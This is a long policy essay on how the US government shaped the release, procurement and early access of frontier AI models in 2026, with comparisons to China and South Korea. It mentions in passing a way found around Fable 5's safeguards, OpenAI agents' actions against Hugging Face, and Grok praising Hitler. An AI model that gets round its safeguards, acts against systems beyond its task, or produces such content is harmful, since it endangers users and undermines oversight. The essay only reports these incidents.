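On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, after showing officials its plans and the model's abilities. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company said it was starting, "at their request", with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

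The restriction began five weeks before the framework meant to govern such requests was completed, and it lasted 12 days. No agency published an order or explained its concerns about the model.

The evidence of coercion is mixed under the questions in Vullo. The government plainly had power over OpenAI and had used it a fortnight earlier against a competitor, Anthropic, whose Fable 5 was still offline on the day OpenAI agreed. OpenAI also changed its plans against its wishes. But nobody has published the request itself, which a judge would want to read before deciding, and there is no public evidence that an official mentioned consequences. OpenAI may have thought that a short delay was better than an argument, or that the officials had a point.

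### A framework that nobody outside may read

Officials finished the framework at the end of July, and on 4 August they discussed it at the White House with staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

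Outsiders know about the framework mainly from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with restricted access, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix anything.

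The framework excludes open models. This is odd, because early review is most valuable when a release cannot be undone. Officials could reply that the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models. That is a fair reason to start with closed models, but a poor reason to exclude an open model that crosses the same threshold.

The larger developers also helped shape the rules. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read the rules.

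Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on limiting abuses of government power, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmark, and that officials had already disclosed the framework to private companies. It added that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards, and investors were committing money, without knowing the federal rules. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

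On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of 30 documents, 60 pages in all:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government claims that releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security".
- The only document it lists on the legal authority for the framework is a May draft of an executive order, which it withheld as legal advice and internal deliberation.
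- The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview.

The government's claim about the framework is surprising because it went over the text with so many companies. The claim could still be true, since officials may show classified papers to people who hold clearances. But they could protect the benchmark and still publish how long a review lasts, who decides, and what a company may do if it disagrees, none of which would help an attacker. By early November the White House had not published the framework, and no court had ruled on the refusal.

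### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A licensing system exists if a company needs the government's approval before it releases a product and can expect a penalty for going ahead without it.
2. The government can impose a severe penalty almost at once, as it did with the June export-control order.
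3. It imposed that penalty hours after the developer had refused a request from officials.
4. The next developer to receive a request changed its plans and waited for approval.
5. The framework makes such requests a regular procedure for leading closed models.
6. Developers of those models therefore need the government's approval in practice, although no law requires it.

The second and fourth premises are well supported. The third is true, but the officials' motive is open to dispute. They were reacting to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, which is a more specific concern than a failure to submit to review. However, Kessler's July testimony connected the export controls with the executive order, and a developer that heard it would have good reason to think that declining a review was risky.

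The fifth premise is the weakest, because the framework is secret. It may contain a clear right to refuse, or a promise that the developer can proceed if it hears nothing within 30 days. The messages about "cleared" partners suggest that officials approve who gets a model early, but a developer might still be free to skip early access and release the model straight to the public.

In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who describes the framework as a system of soft compliance. Although review is voluntary on paper, she thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

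### What the government's defenders can reply

The most natural reply is that developers take part because they benefit, and that it would be strange to call Anthropic and OpenAI victims of a policy they had asked for. The Congressional Research Service expects early review to improve the chances of finding dangerous abilities in time and to give companies closer cooperation with security agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing long before anyone threatened them with export controls. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block high-risk models, and an OpenAI executive told Politico that no lab should make such decisions unilaterally.

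This is good evidence that they want testing, but it does not show that they want this version of it. Anthropic asked for mandatory tests and independent evaluation, which would apply to its competitors too. Altman seemed unhappy about the delay of GPT-5.6. Participation also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service mentions more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and the risk that hackers will target the sensitive material collected in government systems.

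Just Security offers a less flattering explanation for the companies' cooperation. Leading developers may welcome informal control because they expect to influence it and because it can keep smaller competitors out. If so, the government is not coercing the big companies, and it is the smaller competitors left out of the arrangement who have a grievance.

Defenders can also point out that no law punishes refusal. Just Security expects courts to act quickly against any compulsory permit that lacks a plausible basis in statute. The Congressional Research Service, writing a month after the export-control order, still treated refusal as a real possibility and warned that it could leave gaps in coverage. But Rhode Island's commission had no power to punish distributors either, and the Supreme Court ruled against it anyway. The Commerce Department does have such a power, and a developer that loses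 its main product on a Friday evening cannot wait months for a judge to decide whether the department used it properly. The threat of an order may therefore work even if the order would not survive in court.

Finally, the evidence on Mythos and the Hugging Face attack gives officials good reason to look at a powerful model before millions of people can use it, and a few weeks' delay does far less harm than a major cyberattack. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. These are strong reasons to review models, but they don't justify making developers guess what the reviewers want or keeping the public from knowing who was allowed to use a model first.

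On the present evidence, the government operated a de facto licence for GPT-5.6 in June and July, since OpenAI waited for an approval that no law required. Whether the framework extends this to the whole industry is less certain, because the evidence is a single 12-day delay. The best test would be for a leading developer to refuse a request and release its model anyway. If officials then took no action against it, the critics' case would be much weaker.

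The lack of reasons and review is a problem whether or not developers are free to refuse. If they are, the government should easily be able to tell them so in public.

### China's open requirement

China makes approval compulsory and publishes the rule. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot. Companies that use a model only for research or internal work are exempt.

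The Chinese procedure is also effectively a licence. Its name means "filing", but a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service until the regulator accepts the filing.

A technical document from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and calls for companies to prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled from that bank. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones, so a company cannot pass by making a chatbot that refuses everything. The regulator publishes the names of registered services and had listed 302 by the end of 2024.

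| | American framework | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order, with no statute behind it | Published rules issued by seven government bodies |
| What it covers | Leading closed models with advanced hacking abilities | Public services that could influence opinion |
| Main purpose of the tests | Finding dangerous cyber abilities | Controlling content, including political content |
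| Freedom to refuse | Yes on paper, doubtful in practice | None for a covered service |
| What the public can see | The executive order | The rules, the test criteria and the list of registered services |
| Independent review | None in the executive order | Very little in practice |

A Chinese start-up therefore knows more about what its regulator expects than an American start-up knows about the White House framework. It can prepare for the tests, estimate the cost and see which competitors have passed. But the published rules require it to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that might undermine the state. Publishing the rules makes the censorship predictable, but it is still an abuse. By the six tests, China's system does better than the American framework on legal authority and much worse on purpose and proportion, because it protects the government from criticism by restricting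 what hundreds of services may say.

The American framework could move in the same direction. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly demanding changes to what a model says as a condition of release, or giving only one political party early access before an election. It has no evidence that either has happened. Outsiders would struggle to detect either one, whereas a published rule requiring loyal answers would face a First Amendment lawsuit within days.

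A formal licensing requirement would also have dangers, because it would bind developers that can now at least try to refuse review. An informal arrangement can end with a phone call, but Congress may find a licensing requirement hard to abolish once an agency has staff and procedures for approving models.

Even so, an open licence is less dangerous in a country with independent courts and competitive elections, because a company can challenge a refusal, competitors can compare how officials treated them, and voters can blame someone for the result. Without those institutions, publishing the rule mainly helps companies obey it. The United States has the institutions, but it makes little use of them by keeping its framework secret.

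## How governments favour some suppliers

A government that punishes one developer usually gives more business to the others. In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so it needed other systems for that work.

Favouritism means giving a supplier an advantage for reasons other than how well it meets the government's need. A complaint from a losing bidder proves little, because most losing bidders think they deserved to win. Outsiders can check a choice if officials publish their criteria in advance, let any qualified company bid, and explain the decision to losing bidders. Officials who do none of this may still pick the best product, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did. A classified network is a good reason to keep some technical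 requirements secret, but not to hide how officials weighed price against performance.

### Buying outside the usual rules

The Pentagon buys much of its software through "other transaction" agreements, which NASA first used in the 1950s to move faster in the space race. Most contracting regulations do not apply to them, and neither does the Competition in Contracting Act. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes how a company can get from a sales pitch to a long-term deal:

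1. The Pentagon describes a problem, and companies propose solutions in short papers, slides and video demonstrations.
2. Officials judge each proposal on its merits, without a formal set of criteria fixed beforehand, and can choose several.
3. The winners build prototypes on terms they negotiate individually, including who owns the data and the intellectual property.
4. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can go straight to full production without holding another competition.

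Losing companies have little recourse, because it is unclear how far they can challenge such an award in court. The public cannot easily track the spending, because the Pentagon does not publish the yearly list it sends Congress and the agreements do not appear in the usual database of federal contracts. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth. By 2024 it was making about 7,400 a year, worth $18 billion. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some use of these agreements, told the Bulletin that they were a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

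Ordinary procurement rules can also favour some suppliers. Five long-established defence contractors receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract spending, partly because they know how to handle its paperwork. The data company Palantir had to sue the government in 2016 to win an Army contract. A faster procurement route improves competition by helping newcomers, but it removes most of the evidence of whether the competition was fair.

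The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for prototypes, and its contract notice described OpenAI's as an other transaction agreement. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four companies would then compete with each other for individual tasks. This competition is real but limited to companies the Pentagon had already picked.

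### OpenAI's agreement for classified systems

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* argues that the government granted OpenAI the protections it had just refused Anthropic.

The contract wording published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) only partly supports the charge. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic rejected. The limit on weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them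 later would not loosen the contract. The published clause does give a date for the directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the Pentagon's rules on intelligence gathering.

OpenAI did better on surveillance. Language added on 2 March prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. This is close to what Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

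The strongest evidence of unequal treatment concerns technical control. The Pentagon said it feared tampering by Anthropic, which had no access to its models once they were deployed. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, behind safeguards that it controls and can update, and its own cleared staff help operate them. OpenAI therefore has more opportunity to interfere with its models than Anthropic did. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more because it accepted the any-lawful-use term, but accepting that term did not make its models harder to tamper with.

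The full contract might explain the difference. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. That section could limit what OpenAI may change. In two other documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to minimise how often its models refuse military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such term.

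OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. Warren later asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic in February. The answer would do much to settle whether this was favouritism or a negotiation that one company handled better.

### Eight suppliers and no published criteria

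On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives one reason for having so many, which is to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. This approach is sensible, and if the Pentagon had taken it a year earlier, Anthropic's refusal would have mattered much less.

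The announcement does not explain how officials chose these eight. Reflection is the hardest choice to explain, because it had not released a model to the public. One of its investors is 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. According to the Bulletin, he led the deal. Warren asked what criteria Reflection had met and whether any Pentagon official had been in touch with Trump Jr. about the award. Her question is not evidence that one had. Reflection planned to build open models, which the armed forces could run and modify without the developer's help, so officials may have had a good reason to want it, which they could easily have stated. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the award was made on merit or as a favour to the president's family, which is unfair to Reflection if it earned its place.

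Warren also objected that officials reportedly hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its limits. There is nothing wrong with that hope, because any customer may use competing offers to get better terms. The Pentagon would have been wiser to rely on competing offers in February than to make threats.

The Pentagon has kept adding AI suppliers but has not become more open. At the end of August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on its general AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). After Trump ordered a new name for the office that made the 2025 awards, outside experts urged the office to publish as much as it used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

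### Political conditions on what a model says

Governments can also favour suppliers through the requirements they set for what they buy. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not favour dogmas, and the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a supplier breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

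Much of this is ordinary purchasing. A benefits office needs a chatbot that answers veterans' questions correctly and doesn't argue about politics. The order also lets a supplier comply by disclosing its model's instructions and evaluations, without handing over the weights.

The neutrality principle is more worrying because there is no agreed way to measure neutrality. A developer that wants federal business has to guess what officials will consider partisan, which is fairly easy when an order names only their political opponents' beliefs. A good test of whether officials are sincere about neutrality is how they respond to a model that errs in the opposite direction. The Pentagon announced xAI's award less than a week after the company's model, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts.

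The First Amendment gives developers some protection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide what its money paid for but could not use it to control what the groups said outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify how its own copy of a model answers, but would struggle to defend a demand about the version everyone else uses. However, training is expensive, so developers prefer to do it once. A developer might adjust its main model to suit the government, which would change what the public reads even if no official had asked for that.

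The order is still far milder than China's registration rules, because an American developer can turn down federal business and say what it likes. The order would become overreach if officials used its vague wording to cancel the contracts of companies that had annoyed them.

### When the state owns shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money was mostly grants that Congress had funded to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States, which the administration turned into a purchase of shares below the market price. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Two weeks earlier Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign over his business ties to China. Trump dropped the complaint once talks on a deal began, so it is hard to know how freely Intel agreed.

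Trump has since suggested something similar for AI developers, saying on 5 June 2026 that the government might take direct stakes in leading ones and naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, an idea Anthropic stayed out of. Trump's stated reason was that the American people should profit from AI (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). By early July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that all the leading companies give the government 5% (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). None of the reports described a completed deal.

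If a few companies come to earn a large part of the country's income, the public should receive some of it, and government shareholdings are one way to arrange that. But a government that holds shares in these companies also decides who gets contracts, whose models it tests first and whose it takes offline.

Suppose the government owns 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion. The government then imposes an export order on that developer's main competitor, and the developer's shares rise by 2% as customers switch. The order has increased the value of the government's stake by $1 billion. The officials who signed it may never have thought about the shares, but the competitor cannot know that, and a judge would have one more reason to doubt their purpose.

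Taking a 5% stake in every leading developer, as Altman suggested, would remove the government's incentive to favour one over another, but it would still have an incentive to protect them all against start-ups, open models and expensive safety rules. Norway's oil fund largely avoids this problem because it invests only abroad, in companies that Norway does not regulate. An American fund of American AI shares would hold companies that its own government regulates. Independent managers without voting rights would help, but the Treasury would still gain whenever the companies did.

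It would also be hard to tell whether a company had given shares freely or in exchange for favourable treatment. The report that OpenAI had discussed a 5% stake, covered in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), appeared on 2 July, while OpenAI was waiting for the government's approval to release GPT-5.6 widely. The idea of donating shares was several weeks older than the delay, and nothing connects the two. But an offer from a company awaiting approval cannot look entirely voluntary, and a competitor that makes no offer may wonder whether its own approval will take longer.

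### How leading firms gain from rules they help to write

Regulators are supposed to protect the public from an industry's mistakes, but they sometimes come to serve the industry instead, which economists call capture. This rarely requires bribery, because officials need technical knowledge that only the companies have and regularly meet the same few executives. Some officials also hope to work in the industry later. Over time, they can come to see the industry's view as the only informed one.

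The Pentagon's 2025 contracts show how this can begin. According to The Intercept, the four developers agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, comment on its plans for adopting the technology and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and the Pentagon's future plans for AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She thinks their forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have focused on dangers that make the companies look important, such as an arms race.

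The Pentagon should listen to the people who build AI systems, since they often find faults first, but it is dangerous to have no other source of advice. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its own work on testing major weapons systems and assessing the risk to civilians. The Center also doubts whether the Pentagon can get enough data about privately owned AI systems to check them properly.

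Leading companies can gain even from a strict rule. If a safety review cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the review, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company may sincerely believe in the review and still benefit from it. It benefits more if it helps decide what the review measures, because it can suggest tests that suit the way it already works. Executive Order 14409 told agencies to design the review of new models "with AI developers", and Just Security notes that the order mentioned no other group.

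Companies also spend money on lobbying and campaign contributions. The Bulletin examined nine AI firms that had recent Pentagon awards or large stakes in firms that did. Their annual spending on defence lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million within a decade. Their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. Older contractors still spend far more, and these figures don't show that any company bought a contract. People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at the defence AI company Scale AI, and the under secretary of the Army came from the weapons maker Anduril.

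The R Street Institute expects the dispute with Anthropic to make this worse. When companies cannot predict what the government will do to them, it becomes rational for them to spend money on befriending officials instead of on research. Punishing one supplier therefore encourages the others to seek favour, even if officials never ask them to.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea also wanted national champions in AI, but it chose them in public. In August 2025 its science ministry picked teams led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research from fifteen applicants. The ministry would give them computing power, data and help with recruiting so that they could build Korean models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's best. It planned to evaluate the teams about every six months until two were left.

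The first evaluation, in January 2026, awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' experience. LG came first, and the ministry eliminated NC AI for its low score. It also eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, because its model used a component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba and so failed a requirement that teams develop their own.

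The contest had flaws. The ministry should have defined more precisely, before the contest began, how much borrowed technology a "Korean" model could contain, because the teams and their critics argued over this. After the eliminations, the ministry opened an unplanned place for one more team. Naver and NC AI declined to try again, and a smaller company, Motif Technologies, won the place in February. That brought the number of teams to four, with further eliminations to come.

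South Korea's government is still choosing which companies to favour, and it may choose badly. But a company that lost could see its score and the rule it had broken, and the public could see that Naver had lost despite its size. The American awards of May 2026 gave losing companies and the public no such information. A ministry choosing suppliers for a secret military network could not copy everything South Korea did, but it could publish the weight it gave each criterion and the date of the next round.

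### Soft nationalisation

The most complete form of favouritism would be a single supplier controlled by the state. Full nationalisation means the government takes ownership of a company, normally with compensation. Soft nationalisation leaves the company in private hands while the government gradually takes over its important decisions, such as who may use a model and when to release it.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the United States might get there:

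1. The government gains visibility through testing, reports on large training runs and notice of incidents.
2. It gains a say over certain releases and users.
3. It brings the developers into its own operations, with classified versions of their models, secure sites and priority access to chips and electricity.
4. If all this fails, or after a serious crisis, it considers taking them over.

The article concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way but that the United States is not close to the last step, which would raise difficult questions about compensation, antitrust law and the Constitution. It predicts that developers will end up like defence contractors, privately owned but dependent on the state.

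Soft nationalisation is a useful term, but it is easy to apply too broadly. A government that requires food companies to report contamination has not nationalised them, even softly. The deciding factor is whether the company can still refuse. By that measure, testing agreements are not soft nationalisation, though the 12-day hold on GPT-5.6 came closer.

China could take over a developer much more easily, but according to The Cairo Review it has little reason to. Chinese officials can already steer companies through registration, purchasing and the supply of computing power. A takeover might drive away the researchers who made the company valuable.

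### A single national project

Some people want the government to build the most advanced AI itself. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how such a project might work without taking a position on whether it should exist. The government might not need to buy any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it could require them to accept its contracts, then direct so much of the country's computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is uncertain whether courts would allow this. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills, even though his aim was simpler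 and the country was at war in Korea.

The best argument for a single project is security, because one guarded site is easier to protect than five commercial ones. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a trained model.

A single project would also end the race between American companies. Today, a developer that finds something alarming in a new model has to consider that a competitor may release a similar one next month. A project with no domestic competitors could stop and investigate. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to keep that option open and to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they cannot do it safely.

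The main argument against a single national AI project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever ran the project would control the most capable AI in the country, and in the United States that person would answer to the president. Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance in February 2026, but under a single project there would be no separate supplier that could refuse. Officials who wanted to misuse the model would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

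Competitors also catch each other's mistakes. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic used other companies' models to argue that the danger was smaller than officials thought. Outside investigators examined what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. In a secret project, the people who made an error might be the only ones able to notice it.

A single American AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project would not end the race with China either. The Cairo Review warns that if the United States treats frontier AI only as an advantage to deny to China, Chinese leaders will see every tie between American developers and the government as evidence of an effort to contain them. They would probably see such a project the same way, which would give them a reason to hurry. The project's American leaders would then be under pressure to hurry too, which would weaken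 the best reason for having a single project.

On balance, the arguments against a single project are stronger, because the government could get most of the benefits without a monopoly. It can help several companies protect their models from spies, and Congress could require all of them to pause at the same danger signs. Neither step would be as thorough as a single project, but both would leave other developers in place if one of them, or the government, was wrong.

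If the government did build one, Hastings-Woodhouse would want it to have a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid the training of each new model, a separate team to estimate the risks, and a protected way for staff to object. She also wants plans for both theft by outsiders and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Congress would have to create the board by statute and protect its members from dismissal, because a president who could replace them at will might respond to a refusal by appointing people who would approve the training.

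## Who gets the strongest models first

Under a single national project, the people in charge would decide who could use the country's best AI. While several companies still build frontier models, developers and officials share that decision, and in 2026 they often gave the strongest models to a short list of organisations first.

Selective access means giving a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to chosen governments, firms or people. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about disinformation, and RUSI sees the restrictions of 2026 as a consolidation of that practice. Access is now more valuable because the models are far more useful, and the government has started helping to decide who gets it.

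### The four groups

Governments want to know whether a model is dangerous, but they also want to use it. The NSA spies on foreign networks, so early access to a model that finds software flaws could tempt it to keep some of those flaws secret. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model under a published statute, while American officials rely on a classified threshold and the developers' cooperation.

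**Outside evaluators** test a model and report on its safety and security, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for Mythos Preview. Evaluators often need a version with fewer safeguards, and RUSI expects them to need more access as models become more sophisticated. There is no agreed standard for how much access is enough. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and some security researchers say they don't understand what kind of access a developer has given them.

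**Defenders of critical systems** use a model to find and fix flaws in software that many people depend on, such as a web browser or the controls of a power grid.

**Favoured customers** get a model early because they spend a lot, have invested in the developer or have connections in government. Nobody who runs an early-access programme acknowledges having such members, and they are hard to identify because a company can also qualify as a member of another group. Amazon, for example, has a strong claim to be a defender because it runs servers that much of the internet depends on, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models.

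### Developers' lists and the government's lists

When a developer turns a company away, the company can try a competitor and the developer loses the sale, but a government refusal may close every American developer to that company. The government also owes people equal treatment and reasons for its decisions, obligations that private sellers mostly don't have. A developer's choice of who gets access can be unfair or self-serving, but it is overreach only if officials are behind it.

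By the summer of 2026 it was hard to tell whether developers or the government were choosing who got early access to new models. According to Leicht, Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos and the government stopped it. On 14 July the White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI and helps get them fixed. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) noted that Gold Eagle rested on no new statutory authority. On 17 July CNBC reported that it would also decide which organisations could join the launch of a new model. Quartz (2026) summarised the plan as a central government body whose approval developers would need before bringing in a partner. The White House called participation voluntary, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin,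 2026) reported that CNBC's sources disagreed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders what its *Project Glasswing* calls a head start. Mythos Preview was built as a general-purpose model, and its hacking ability came from its skill at understanding and changing complex software. Anthropic was concerned that releasing the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, according to Nolan (2026). Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them free use up to a limit and charged for any use beyond that.

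On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements.

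These criteria are sensible but leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. Thousands of organisations could claim that an attack on them would be catastrophic, and an outsider cannot tell why Anthropic chose one water company over another.

Anthropic is more specific about its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three tiers:

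- Defense Access is for people who investigate attacks and check for flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days.
- Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. Applicants need evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. The target is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
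- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no deadline.

Less is known about the government's own list than about the other two. The Trump administration approved about 20 customers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI did not name them and, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, did not disclose what kinds of organisations they were. OpenAI told Fortune that it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

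| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Government-cleared partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic, increasingly with US officials | Anthropic, with US officials for the top tier | US officials, from names that developers suggest |
| Criteria | General | Detailed, at least for the two lower tiers | Unpublished |
| How long access lasts | No end date announced | Until Anthropic narrows or withdraws it | 13 days ahead of the public for GPT-5.6, with no limit in Executive Order 14409 |
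| If refused | No appeal announced | Reapply after seven days | No appeal announced |

None of the three offers an independent appeal. This matters least for the Cyber Verification Program, because an applicant who knows what evidence was missing can find it and reapply.

### The case for a head start

Knowing about a flaw in widely used software is equally useful to someone who wants to repair it and someone who wants to exploit it. If both get a powerful model on the same day, the attacker has an advantage, because one unrepaired flaw is enough to get in, while the defender has to find and repair every flaw and test the repairs. A head start gives defenders time to do some of this work before attackers can use the model.

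Glasswing's early results support this argument, at least for finding flaws. In under two months, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. But a head start only helps if defenders use it for repairs, and Anthropic says the slow part is now checking the flaws, telling the people responsible and repairing the software.

The head start also has to end before attackers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. At the end of that month, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported two security evaluations in which Chinese models had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If those American models include Mythos Preview, the head start lasted less than three months.

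### An invented example: the 30-day head start

Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in each of 1,500 computer systems. The developer gives the model to trusted partners, who run 600 of the systems, and plans to release it to the public after 30 days. The partners repair ten systems a day, so they have repaired 300 by the release date. The other 1,200 systems (80%) are still exposed when attackers get the model.

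An immediate release would still have been worse. Suppose the owners of the other 900 systems would repair 15 a day once they had the model. Attackers would start with 1,500 exposed systems after an immediate release, compared with 1,200 after the head start. On each of the next 30 days, the head start would leave 300 fewer systems exposed than an immediate release would have at the same point.

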